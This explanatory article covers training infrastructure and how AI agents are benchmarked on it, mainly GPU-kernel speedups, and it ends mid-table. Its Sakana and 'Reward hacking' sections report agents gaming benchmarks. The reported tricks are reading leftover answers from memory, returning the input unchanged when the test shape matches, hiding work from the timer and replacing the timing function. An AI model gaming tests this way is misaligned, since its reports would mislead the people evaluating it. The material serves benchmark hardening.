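# Evaluations of AI agents that build and run machine-learning training infrastructure

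## What is training infrastructure, and why are AI agents tested on it?

Training infrastructure is the hardware and software used to train an AI model. It consists of the processors that do the arithmetic, the programs that divide the work among them, the networks and storage that supply them with data, and the monitoring that shows engineers whether the system is working. The largest models train for weeks on thousands of processors at once, with engineers on call throughout.

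Researchers now test whether AI agents can do this engineering. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a command line, a text editor and the processors, until it finishes a task or uses up its budget. The tests range from rewriting one slow program to finding out why a run on many machines has stopped. The scores are hard to interpret without some idea of what the work involves, and following one training run is the easiest way to get it.

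### From script to cluster

A training run starts with a script, usually a short program that defines a model and points to its data. The script gives the model a batch of text and computes the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts that text. It then computes the gradient, which shows which way to change each of the model's parameters to reduce the loss, and changes each one slightly in that direction. This sequence is called a step, and a run repeats it many thousands of times. The arithmetic happens on a GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip that does many simple calculations in parallel. The script uses the GPU by launching kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two matrices.

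A toy model can be trained on one GPU. Training Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), took 6,144 GPUs and 21.9 days. A single GPU working at the same pace would have needed well over two centuries, and it would not have had enough memory to hold the model.

Reflection's GPUs sit four to a node, which is one server, and 18 nodes share a rack. The links between GPUs, called the interconnect, are much faster within a rack than between racks. Each GPU can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with others in its rack, but only 400 gigabits a second with those in other racks, which is well under a tenth as much. The engineers therefore kept the pieces of the model that communicate most within single racks. Delay also grows with distance. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Meta's clusters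 of more than 100,000 GPUs, which spread over several buildings, a message to another rack in the same zone takes 7 times as long as one within the rack, and a message to another building takes 30 times as long.

This traffic exists because distributed training, the training of one model on many GPUs, requires the GPUs to exchange data at every step. In the simplest arrangement, each GPU holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the batch, so each computes a different gradient. Before the model can be updated, the GPUs must add these gradients together and each receive the total. This exchange is called an all-reduce. It is the best-known collective operation, which is a communication step that involves every GPU in a group. Other collective operations gather pieces of data from every GPU or give each GPU one piece of a sum. Since every GPU in the group has to take part, one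 slow or failed GPU holds up the rest.

Something will fail during a three-week run, so the program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything it needs to resume. According to *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a talk from Argonne National Laboratory (Foreman, 2026), this includes the model's parameters, the optimizer's running statistics (about twice the size of the model), the step number, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. The checkpoint for a 20-billion-parameter model was 232 gigabytes. Saving it paused training for about 24 seconds, or about 5 seconds when most of the writing happened in the background.

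How well does a run use its hardware? The usual measure is utilisation, in full "model FLOPs utilisation" or MFU, the arithmetic that training strictly requires as a share of what the chips could do at their rated peak:

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{6 \times N \times T}{G \times P}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters that each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through, *T* the tokens processed per second, *G* the number of GPUs and *P* the peak operations per second of one GPU. The 6 is a rule of thumb that counts two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four to compute the gradient. Beam's training ran at 21% in steady state and 18% on average, including the slow periods after restarts. The engineers also tracked goodput, the share of elapsed time spent on steps that the final model kept, which was 77%. Multiplying 18% by 77% shows that roughly a seventh of the chips' theoretical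 capacity over those three weeks went into the finished model. Better engineering could raise that share a lot, though nobody expects it to reach 100%.

### Building, operating and speeding up

Work on such a system falls into three jobs. The first is building a distributed run, which means turning the script into a program that computes the same thing on many machines. An engineer has to decide how to split the model over the GPUs, put the right collective operations in the right places, give every GPU the right data and write checkpoints that a later job can load. Steps that are trivial on a laptop also become serious problems at scale. Loading PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, accesses thousands of small files. Foreman explains that when 50,000 processes do this at once, they overwhelm a supercomputer's shared file system before the first training step. The remedy was to copy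 the software to each node's own disk, with every node that had a copy passing it on to others.

Operating a run means keeping it going. If a node fails about once a year, a job on 16,000 nodes will see around 44 failures a day, any one of which can stop it. Beam's pretraining went through 103 recoveries. Half of them reached a first new step within 9.7 minutes, but the hardware then took most of an hour to return to full speed, and in 19 cases the run crashed again before it did. A run can also hang without a visible crash. In May 2026, a run on Argonne's Aurora supercomputer stopped logging after its 37th step, with no error message or dead process. After half an hour, a watchdog program killed the job, replaced one node on a guess and started again, and the second attempt trained normally. Agent benchmarks have begun to cover this kind of work as well. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues,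 2026) tests agents on managing computing infrastructure in general, sorting tasks by system layer, stage of operation and risk.

The third job is to make a working run faster. Beam's engineers noticed that one kernel, which only rescales numbers between larger operations, occupied so many of each GPU's processing units that too few remained for communication, so data transfers stalled. They swapped in another implementation of the kernel, and each step took 10% less time, which is a large saving on 6,144 GPUs. To find the problem, they had to look at how computation and communication compete, because a test of the kernel alone would have missed it.

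The jobs overlap. For the last fifth of Beam's steps, the team relaunched the run with accumulated fixes to alerts, checkpoint timing and hardware checks, and goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. These fixes were operating work, but they sped up the run more than the kernel did.

### When the loss stops falling

Research reasoning, unlike infrastructure work, involves choosing questions, designing experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to try next. A researcher decides how many layers the model should have, which data to train on and how large the updates should be, and then judges whether a better score means a better method. In principle, the two are cleanly separated, with research determining what the script should define and infrastructure work making the machines compute it quickly and without stopping.

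If the loss falls steadily for a week and then goes flat, one possible cause is a faulty GPU. Hardware sometimes produces a wrong number without raising an error. *TrainSDC* (2026) and other work call this silent data corruption, and the damage may become visible only much later. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) imitated such faults by flipping single bits inside matrix multiplications while training small models. Many flips had no measurable effect, but others caused jumps in the loss, lasting changes in the parameters, or not-a-number (NaN) values. They injected faults more often than operators report them on real clusters, but Google had disruptions from silent data corruption every week or two while training its Gemini models, and Meta counted six in a 54-day run.

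Another candidate is a bug in the way GPUs combine their gradients. If the program leaves out an all-reduce, each GPU continues with only a partial sum. *TTrace* (2025) lists this classic error among the silent bugs of distributed training. In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues at Amazon (2026) report the opposite mistake. They found a framework that summed some of a model's gradients a second time across eight GPUs, so those parameters received eight times the gradient they should have.

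Or the idea may have been bad: every machine is computing exactly what the script defines, but the updates are too large, the data are poor, or the new architecture does not learn well.

The loss curve alone is not enough to tell whether a training run has gone wrong. Altenbernd and colleagues could not distinguish some of the small loss spikes they had caused from ordinary training noise. Wen and colleagues found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models, and 32 of them were silent, meaning that training continued with no error and a falling loss. In one case, the software had loaded a set of weight matrices with their rows and columns swapped. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but then fell normally.

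So the engineer has to experiment, and the division is no longer clean. The best-documented case is in Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which describes training SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, on 384 GPUs. After the team fixed a storage bottleneck, a slow data loader and a shuffling fault, training ran smoothly for two days. At about a trillion tokens, the loss was falling and the logs showed nothing wrong, but the model was scoring lower than its predecessor had at the same stage, even though the predecessor was little more than half the size.

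The team listed the differences between the two projects that it had not yet tested separately. It most suspected tensor parallelism, a way of splitting each layer between GPUs. The team trained a smaller model with and without the split, keeping everything else the same, and the split version was worse. It then compared the weights and found that both halves of every layer had started from the same random seed, so their initial values were correlated when they should have been independent. The team fixed this with a couple of lines of code and restarted the run from zero.

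Finding that fault took both infrastructure work and research reasoning. The fault was in the infrastructure, but noticing it took a judgement about how good the model should have been by then, and locating it took a controlled experiment. A score on either kind of work will therefore partly measure the other. The distinction still holds for most tasks, because most infrastructure tasks have a known right answer (getting the same computation to run, or to run faster) and most research questions do not.

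### How an agent evaluation works

The vocabulary is fairly settled. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at it, and a grader as the logic that scores the attempt. The environment is what the agent can see and change, such as files, software and GPUs. The harness is the code that gives the agent its task, runs its answer and computes the score. Engineers also use "harness" for the code that connects a language model to its tools, but "scaffold" is a less confusing name for that. Repeated trials matter because an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. An agent that succeeds three times in four will succeed on three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time, which is poor for an agent left in charge of a cluster.

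*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) contains 25 tasks on speeding up the training and running of AI models. In one, the agent must write a program that ranks the intermediate results a language model stores while reading a long text, so that the least important can be discarded. The agent gets a workspace with rules on what it may change, one GPU, and 24 hours, including time spent waiting for feedback. It can test its program on 63 public texts. When it submits a version, a separate language model first checks for broken rules and for reward hacking, or raising the score by exploiting how it is measured instead of doing the task. A judge running on seven other GPUs then scores the versions that pass, using 1,812 texts that the agent never sees. The agent's final result is its best valid score within the time limit.

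When an agent's task is to make training faster, the natural score is the speedup, which is the reference version's running time divided by that of the agent's version. The easiest way to train faster is to do less training, so the score needs a check. *RSIBench-Infra* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replays fixed inputs through the agent's version and compares its loss and gradient sizes with the original's at each step. A version that fails this check scores zero.

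The significance of a speedup also depends on what it is measured against. Doubling the speed of a neglected script takes an afternoon, while a 5% gain over a library that specialists have tuned for years may be a real achievement. Wu and colleagues start from the official published recipe for each model and say they do not assume it is optimal. Hu and colleagues compare some results with solutions that human experts designed. A strict human baseline is the result of skilled people doing the same task under a stated budget of time or money, and neither comparison quite meets that definition. Such baselines are expensive and rare. The usual example is RE-Bench, an earlier set of research-engineering tasks on which agents and human experts worked under a range of time limits.

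These evaluations also test agents on much smaller and more stable systems than the ones where training runs actually fail. The largest tasks in *RSIBench-Infra* run on 32 processors, and the six models that Hu and colleagues tested used more than 10,000 GPU-hours in total. Beam's pretraining used about that many every two hours.

### Why test this, and what to expect

Researchers care about the results for two reasons. Infrastructure work is part of AI research, so agents that do it well automate part of the work of building their own successors, which Wu and colleagues call a practical component of recursive self-improvement. An AI system that can keep its own training and computing running also depends less on human operators.

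Training already depends only partly on people. In the reinforcement-learning stage of Beam's training, where the model learned from scored attempts at tasks, conventional automation resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures. People had to restore service in two others, where the automation had failed. Engineers still monitored the training in shifts, with handoffs and a shared logbook.

A recurring hypothesis is that agents will improve fastest on tasks where feedback is quick, exact and cheap. One reason is that an agent that can measure its work in seconds can try hundreds of variants within a task. Another is that developers can train each new generation of models on any task that a program can grade. Anthropic lists speed, low cost and objectivity as the strengths of grading by code. It also observes that the quality of research can be judged only relative to the task, and that experts sometimes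 disagree about it.

If the hypothesis is right, agents should learn to write kernels well before they learn to choose research directions. A kernel can be tested by timing it on one GPU. But agents should struggle with some infrastructure faults for much the same reasons that they struggle with research. The seed bug in SmolLM3, for example, took two days and a trillion tokens to show up, and then only as a disappointing score. Agents should improve quickly at small machine-learning experiments with a clear numerical score, whether these are classed as infrastructure or research. Rapid progress on slow, vaguely graded problems would count against the hypothesis, as would a long stall on kernels.

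## How well do agents write GPU kernels, and can the scores be trusted?

Some of the most striking scores for agents that write GPU kernels have turned out to be false, and researchers have spent much of the past two years repairing the tests. This happened even though the task should suit agents well, since the feedback is quick and inexpensive and looks exact.

### What makes a kernel fast

A GPU keeps most of its data in a large main memory and does its arithmetic in thousands of small units on the processor chip, next to much smaller and faster memories. Nvidia's B200, the chip used for many of the 2026 results, can move 8 terabytes a second between main memory and the processor. The arithmetic units can often process data faster than that, so many kernels spend most of their time waiting for memory.

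The usual remedy is fusion, which means doing several operations in one kernel. Suppose a model has to take a billion numbers, add a constant to each, replace the negative results with zero (an operation known as ReLU) and double what is left. At four bytes each, the numbers occupy 4 gigabytes. Ordinary PyTorch launches a separate kernel for each operation, and each kernel reads 4 gigabytes from main memory and writes 4 gigabytes back. A fused kernel reads each number once, does all three operations while the number is on the chip, and writes the result once:

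$$t_{\text{separate}} = \frac{3 \times (4+4)\ \text{GB}}{8{,}000\ \text{GB/s}} = 3\ \text{ms} \qquad\qquad t_{\text{fused}} = \frac{(4+4)\ \text{GB}}{8{,}000\ \text{GB/s}} = 1\ \text{ms}$$

Both versions do the same three billion operations, which would take a B200 less than a tenth of a millisecond if the data were already on the chip. The whole threefold speedup comes from not storing the intermediate results.

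Matrix multiplication is different because it uses every number many times. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications. If the GPU fetched both numbers from main memory for each one, it would have to move 550 gigabytes, which would take 69 milliseconds. Engineers therefore use tiling, in which the kernel copies a small square of each matrix into fast memory and does all the work it can with those squares before fetching the next ones. With 128 by 128 tiles, the kernel uses each number it fetches in 128 multiplications, and moving the data takes about half a millisecond.

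Recent Nvidia GPUs also have matrix units, called Tensor Cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers at once, but only if the code uses them and the numbers are in a suitable format. For 32-bit numbers that format is TF32, which drops some of the trailing digits and can make a large matrix multiplication up to eight times as fast. One line of code turns TF32 on in PyTorch, but it is off by default, so a kernel can beat default PyTorch just by using it.

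Even specialists take a long time to combine these techniques well. FlashAttention, the best-known hand-written kernel, came out five years after the Transformer architecture it speeds up. A version adapted to Nvidia's Hopper GPUs came out two years after those chips were released.

### KernelBench and its measure

Most research on how well agents write GPU kernels builds on *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 250 tasks. Each task gives a language model a short PyTorch program to replace with a faster one. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that can be fused, such as a convolution followed by a ReLU and an addition. Level 3 has 50 complete models, many of them old, such as AlexNet.

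The harness feeds five sets of random numbers, always of the same shape, to both the original program and the replacement. If the outputs agree to within about 0.01, the replacement counts as correct, and the harness then times both programs repeatedly. The benchmark's main measure is the share of tasks on which a model's kernel is correct and also has a speedup above some threshold *p*:

$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(\text{correct}_i \wedge \text{speedup}_i > p\right)$$

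The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it does not. Here are ten invented kernels, the last of which does not compile:

| Kernel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Speedup | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 9.0 | – |

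Eight of the ten kernels are correct, so fast₀ is 80%. Kernel 9 is incorrect, so it doesn't count toward any of the scores, however fast it is. Five kernels are correct and faster than PyTorch, so fast₁ is 50%. Only kernels 7 and 8 are correct and more than twice as fast as PyTorch, so fast₂ is 20%.

Later studies mostly report an average speedup instead. They use the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* speedups together and takes the *n*th root, so that a doubling and a halving cancel out. For the eight correct kernels above, it is 1.31. Some researchers score a slow or broken kernel as 1, because a user would keep the original program, which raises the average to 1.42 across all ten kernels. If a lenient check had passed kernel 9, the average over kernels counted as correct would have been 1.62, so a single false pass can change an average more than a real improvement in the model does.

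The first scores were low. On an Nvidia L40S GPU, with one attempt per task, DeepSeek's R1 model beat ordinary PyTorch on 12% of Level 1 tasks, 36% of Level 2 and 2% of Level 3, and the other models mostly did worse. Many kernels failed to compile or crashed. Ouyang and colleagues found that models did much better when they could see error messages and timings and try again several times. The best fast₁ scores on the three levels rose from 12%, 36% and 12% to 43%, 72% and 18%.

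### METR's study

METR, the evaluation group behind RE-Bench, suspected that these scores understated what models could do. For *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), it first removed 45 of the benchmark's 250 tasks, mainly because a kernel could pass without doing the computation. Some tasks had outputs so close to zero that almost any small number fell within the tolerance. In others, the output barely depended on the input, so a kernel could return the same stored answer every time. METR then added 14 harder tasks based on newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and a video generator.

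METR's agent ran eight attempts at a time on each task. Whenever one finished, another started from an earlier result, chosen partly for its speed, up to a total of 300 for most models. On an H100 GPU, OpenAI's o3-mini reached an average speedup of 1.81. Taking the best kernel from any model raised this to 2.01. The best of the original KernelBench runs, scored the same way, reached 1.05. METR spent up to $35 per agent on a problem, compared with about $1 in the original study, and the whole project took about four weeks of engineering time. At those prices, optimising a program with o3-mini would pay for itself after the program had run for about 27 hours on an H100.

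METR cautioned that the agents were competing with plain PyTorch code on one GPU, that they weren't compared with human engineers, and that the tasks covered inference (running a finished model) but not training. The kernels were never as sophisticated as the best open-source ones, and the agents failed when METR asked them to adapt FlashAttention 2 to new constraints. These results are for models that are now nearly two years old. The more lasting lesson is that testing a model with a cheap, simple agent can badly underestimate it.

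METR also discarded one result because the kernel ran far too fast. The researchers believed it had read the answer that the original program left in memory.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

Less than two weeks later, the same kind of error publicly embarrassed Sakana AI, a Japanese startup. Sakana had announced the AI CUDA Engineer, named after Nvidia's GPU programming platform, and claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), language models including DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1 translated PyTorch code into kernels and optimised them, the system logged the results, and a final stage combined features of the better kernels.

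Users on X then tested the kernels. According to a news story reposted as Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up*, one user measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had reported a speedup, and Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, traced the problem to a subtle mistake in Sakana's code. A user who examined some of the kernels found that they had passed the correctness check without performing the required computation.

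The loophole came from how GPU programs reuse memory. The harness ran the original program first, which left the correct answer in a block of memory that the GPU then marked as free. When the new kernel reserved space for its output, it could receive that same block. A kernel that did nothing would then appear to have produced the right answer almost instantly. KernelBench's own harness ran the two programs in this order, which *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists as one of several weaknesses.

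Sakana apologised. In a statement added to the Hackster.io article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company said the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company said it had closed many of the loopholes and would revise its paper.

That September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published a follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran an improved version of the system on KernelBench's first two levels and got an average speedup of 3.13, which fell to 1.49 when they left out the tasks they considered flawed. They excluded 19 of the 100 tasks at Level 1 and more than two thirds of those at Level 2, many more than METR had. Most of the Level 2 tasks were excluded because a language model rated the original PyTorch code as wasteful, so the 1.49 depends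 on a debatable choice of tasks, though both averages are far below a 100-fold speedup.

### Where false speedups come from

The Sakana case involved one bug, but kernel scores can go wrong in several other ways.

A weak baseline can inflate a kernel's measured speedup. One KernelBench task asks for the product of a diagonal matrix (all zeros except along one diagonal) and an ordinary matrix. The PyTorch version does a full matrix multiplication, although it only needs to scale each row of the ordinary matrix. Lange and colleagues' system wrote a kernel that scales the rows and runs 51 times as fast as the PyTorch version. The kernel does the required computation, but any competent programmer would have made the same change in PyTorch.

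The more widespread problem is TF32, a setting that lets PyTorch use the GPU's matrix units for 32-bit numbers. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that KernelBench times PyTorch with TF32 off, so a model can get a large speedup by calling Nvidia's own matrix library with TF32 on. Zhang and colleagues retested seven models on an H200 GPU with TF32 on in the baseline and stricter correctness tests. The average speedup of the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. At Level 2, the baseline change alone lowered its speedup from 1.67 to 0.88.

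AI can still write fast kernels for some problems. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of them, even though the models in this test could not run their code. Each model wrote five answers per task without feedback, and only the fastest correct one counted. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with BF16, a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses the matrix units by default, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 at Level 2, mostly through fusion. However, the figure of 0.88 shows that much of the earlier 1.43 came from a single setting.

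Lenient checks are a second problem. Zhu and colleagues generated additional test cases for KernelBench kernels and concluded that the benchmark overstated the share of correct ones by 31%. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports a larger comparison, in which KernelBench's original check accepted 93.7% of a collection of kernels. Of those accepted, 1,487 failed a stricter set of tests, and only 14 kernels failed the original check but passed the stricter tests. Rounding differences can't explain all of the 1,487 failures, because 958 of those kernels failed a test that involves no numerical tolerance. One kernel with a recorded speedup of 4.04 returned the same block of memory every time it ran, so each new result would overwrite the last. Another returned not-a-number values when the input contained a million, an ordinary finite number.

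Some tasks have a flaw that no check could fix, because the correct answer is the same for every input. Zhang and colleagues dropped three Level 2 tasks whose correct answer is always zero. Another task applies softmax, which turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1, to lists with only one entry, so the answer is always 1. A kernel from Lange and colleagues' system wrote in the 1 directly and was 124 times as fast as PyTorch.

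Fixed input shapes are also a problem, though researchers disagree about how serious it is. Lange and colleagues timed their kernels on shapes the system had not seen while optimising. Kernels for a normalisation layer and a small linear layer lost speed, but the kernel for a larger block of an image model kept its advantage. Zhang and colleagues consider it legitimate engineering to write a kernel for one particular shape, and deliberately do not vary the shapes in their tests. *KernelGenBench* (2026) gives each method 30 minutes per task and tests each kernel on a grid of combinations of shape, number format and memory layout.

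Zhang and colleagues have a point about training, where a run may use the same shapes for weeks and losing speed on other shapes would matter little. Wrong answers on other shapes are more worrying because they can reveal a numerical weakness. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that passed all the official tests at 5.73 times the baseline's speed but failed on some extra shapes, because it rounded too coarsely and the error grew as the sums got longer. Correcting the rounding cut the speedup to 4.17 times. The agents then built on the corrected version and eventually reached 15.20 times.

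Kernels are hard to time accurately, especially small ones. KernelBench's original ReLU task took 0.013 milliseconds, so short that the delay in launching a kernel could account for most of the measured time. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* enlarged the input so that the task took about 7 milliseconds. Timings also vary because GPUs change their clock speed as they run. Qu and colleagues found that kernels ran about 1.19 times as fast on their own B200s as on the official site, where the clock is fixed.

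### Reward hacking

A program that searches for high scores will find these weaknesses whether or not anyone has noticed them. In the clearest example, from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returns its input unchanged if the input's shape matches the one used in the test. The kernel passes because KernelBench draws its test numbers from between 0 and 1, and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. The harness recorded a 374x speedup. Testing other shapes would not have exposed the trick, because the kernel computes ReLU properly for those. Zhang and colleagues caught it by making the test numbers negative. Their other hidden tests multiply the inputs by 3 or by 0.01.

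Agents that can run their code have more opportunities to cheat. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) saw many kinds of reward hacking when they ran an optimising agent at Nvidia, and flagged 14.5% of its submissions. Some kernels moved their work to a second GPU queue that the timer did not cover. Others computed the answer during the correctness check, stored it, and returned the stored copy whenever the harness timed them. Some replaced the timing function. The team responded by giving each run fresh inputs at new memory addresses, checking for changes to the timer, and having a language model read the code of every submission. A person also reviews any kernel the team proposes as a new baseline.

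With repairs like these, obvious cheating seems to become rare. Zhang and colleagues had two language models read the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch under the stricter rules, and confirmed only four hacks. But such audits can only find tricks that the judges recognise, and reading the code is becoming impractical for people. The median kernel from Qu and colleagues' system is about 7,000 lines long.

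The definition of reward hacking is not always clear either. For about the first third of the search that produced Qu and colleagues' best result, the kernels leading to that result timed several variants on first use to choose between them. Many ordinary software libraries do this, but Qu and colleagues classed it as reward hacking and banned it. Removing it reduced the kernels' speed by 6%, which the agents soon recovered.

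### Scoring against the hardware limit

A baseline can always turn out to be weak, so Lin and colleagues also measure how close a kernel comes to the fastest time that the chip allows. A kernel has to do a certain amount of arithmetic and move a certain amount of data, and it cannot finish before the slower of the two:

$$T_{\text{limit}} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

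In the fusion example, the arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond and moving the data takes 1 millisecond, so no kernel can finish in less than 1 millisecond. The fused kernel already runs in that time, so further work would not make it faster.

The benchmark has 235 problems taken from 124 AI models, all timed on a B200. A kernel's score depends on its own time $T_k$, the limit and a baseline time $T_b$:

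$$S = \frac{T_b - T_{\text{limit}}}{(T_k - T_{\text{limit}}) + (T_b - T_{\text{limit}})}$$

Suppose the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 50. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, one that takes 75 microseconds scores 0.67, and one that takes 60 scores 0.83. Only a kernel that reaches the limit scores 1. The baseline is harder to beat than KernelBench's because Lin and colleagues had agents optimise the PyTorch code first. They also keep the baseline secret.

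Speedup over PyTorch is a poor guide to how much faster a kernel could still get. Across the benchmark's workloads, Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two (0.10), and a kernel can be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum the chip allows. For KernelBench, *SOLAR* (2026), which describes the tool that calculates these limits, reports that the average gap between ordinary PyTorch and the limit is 4.3 times for Level 1, 21.6 for Level 2 and 54.6 for Level 3. A twofold speedup on a complete model (Level 3) is therefore modest. An average speedup of 10 on single operations (Level 1) would exceed the average limit and suggest a broken test, which is roughly what happened at Sakana.

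The limit is only an estimate. The tool uses the shapes of the data but not the values, so a kernel that exploits regularity in the values could legitimately beat the limit. Heat and power restrictions, on the other hand, may keep real chips from reaching it. Lin and colleagues treat any kernel that beats the limit as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the calculation.

By November 2026, agents' kernels were much faster than this benchmark's baseline. Qu and colleagues at Amazon ran more than a thousand agent sessions at once, all using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. For each problem, one agent read a record of all the correct kernels so far, picked one to improve or asked for a new design, and gave other agents directions to try. The system produced a kernel that the official site accepts as correct for all 235 problems. On the 209 problems it entered publicly, its kernels averaged 4.40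 times the baseline's speed and ranked first on all three leaderboards. The agents never saw official scores, but people chose which kernels to submit and moved computing power to problems where the system was close to first place.

According to Qu and colleagues, a perfect kernel would be about 10 times as fast as the baseline on the single-operation and fused problems, and 38 times as fast on those that use low-precision numbers. The agents' kernels averaged 4.04, 3.62 and 9.19 times as fast, respectively, so they still took very roughly two and a half to four times as long as a perfect kernel would. The agents did worst on plain matrix multiplication and on complete layers. Two of their kernels were slower than the baseline.

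The study also gives some evidence on why agents do well at this work. At first, agents were queuing for GPUs that were all reserved but busy only 13% of the time, because each reservation also covered slow steps such as compiling. After the team moved compiling out of the reservation and made a few other changes, the system tested 3.6 times as many kernels an hour. In a separate comparison, the agent that chose what to try next beat a conventional search algorithm on 35 of 38 problems in the same time. But it had made 2.4 times as many correct attempts, and when Qu and colleagues compared the two after equal numbers of attempts, it was ahead on only 15. Requiring the agents to read reference material made no measurable difference.

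Qu and colleagues ran each of these comparisons only once, so the exact figures may not replicate. Still, the results fit the idea that fast, reliable feedback drives progress. The number of trustworthy measurements the system could make per hour mattered more than how many agents it had or how well they chose.

### Do agents beat expert code?

Agents now sometimes write faster kernels for individual operations than experts have written for production use. Making a complete production system faster is much harder, and the gains have so far been small.

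The best evidence comes from *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which draws 384 tasks from 47 model architectures and compares agents' kernels with production kernels from widely used software such as vLLM and SGLang. Five agents worked on the tasks for a total of 6,900 agent-hours. Their kernels were 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as the production versions when measured alone, but sped up complete models by a factor of at most 1.25.

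The comparison makes a large difference to the result, as three of the 2026 studies show:

| Study | Kernels written by | GPU | Compared with | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.5, without feedback | H200 | PyTorch, matrix units off | 1.43 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.5, without feedback | H200 | PyTorch, matrix units on, stricter tests | 0.88 |
| Qu and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 agents | B200 | PyTorch already optimised by agents | 4.40 |
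| Oliaro and colleagues | Five agents | B200 | Production kernels, one at a time | 1.6 to 6.6 |
| Oliaro and colleagues | Five agents | B200 | Production kernels, in a complete model | At most 1.25 |

The three studies used different tasks, so these numbers can't be used to rank the agents. Only the drop within a single study is a fair comparison.

Part of the drop in the last two rows occurs because a kernel accounts for only part of a model's running time. If a kernel takes up a fifth of that time and an agent makes it three times as fast, the whole model speeds up by a factor of only 1 / (0.8 + 0.2/3), or 1.15. But many of the kernels also stopped working. Only 20% of the agents' winning sets of kernels ran correctly in a complete model without changes. Of the winning kernels for whole layers, 37% broke when combined with the same agent's kernels for smaller operations. When the agents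 rewrote the layer kernels on top of a fixed set of smaller ones, the number of correct winners rose from 45 to 80, so at least some of these failures are avoidable.

Testing kernels in isolation can rank agents in the wrong order. When Oliaro and colleagues tested the kernels separately, Anthropic's Claude Code matched or beat Nvidia's agent system, KDA, at every level. But KDA scored three times as high as Claude Code when the kernels were tested in complete models.

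*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) reached a harsher verdict on off-the-shelf agents. It draws its tasks from records of a working cluster and weights them by importance. The best of six coding agents achieved 10.7% of the performance that the hardware allows, and none matched the kernel already in use. The researchers then built their own agent, which measures where a kernel loses time before each revision and partly restarts when it gets stuck. Some of its kernels outperformed the hand-tuned production versions. The team tested its own agent on its own benchmark, so the result needs repeating elsewhere, but it is consistent with METR's experience that the way an agent works can matter as much as the model inside it. Qu and colleagues cite a third example, *JustGoal*, in which a single agent given only a goal and no expert advice beat open-source libraries on most of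 ten operations on a B200.

Most of this work concerns inference. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes the gradients, and neither KernelBench nor *FastKernels* covers it. Using 2025 models on H100s, Lange and colleagues made forward passes up to 2.5 times as fast but gained less on backward passes, which they found much harder to optimise. Agents have since made progress. *SOL-ExecBench* includes 46 backward-pass problems, and one of them is the kernel whose rounding Qu and colleagues' agents had to correct. The version they submitted runs 11.88 times as fast as the baseline on the official site. Qu and colleagues have not yet run their kernels inside a complete model. They plan to try this with inference software, and expect a smaller gain because that software already uses well-tuned kernels.

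## Can agents set up training across many GPUs?

Agents can write correct code for many single operations that span several GPUs. They have also built complete programs for training small models when given an existing framework to imitate. They are less reliable at writing multi-GPU code than at writing kernels for one GPU. Most of the tests use between 4 and 128 GPUs, far fewer than the thousands used in the largest training runs.

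### Fitting the model into memory

A large model needs many GPUs partly because training takes far more memory than storing the finished model. In a common setup, training uses 16 bytes per parameter. Half of that stores the two running averages kept by Adam, the usual optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates).

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | For 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
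| Weight, as a 16-bit number | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradient, as a 16-bit number | 2 | 140 GB |
| More precise 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 | 280 GB |
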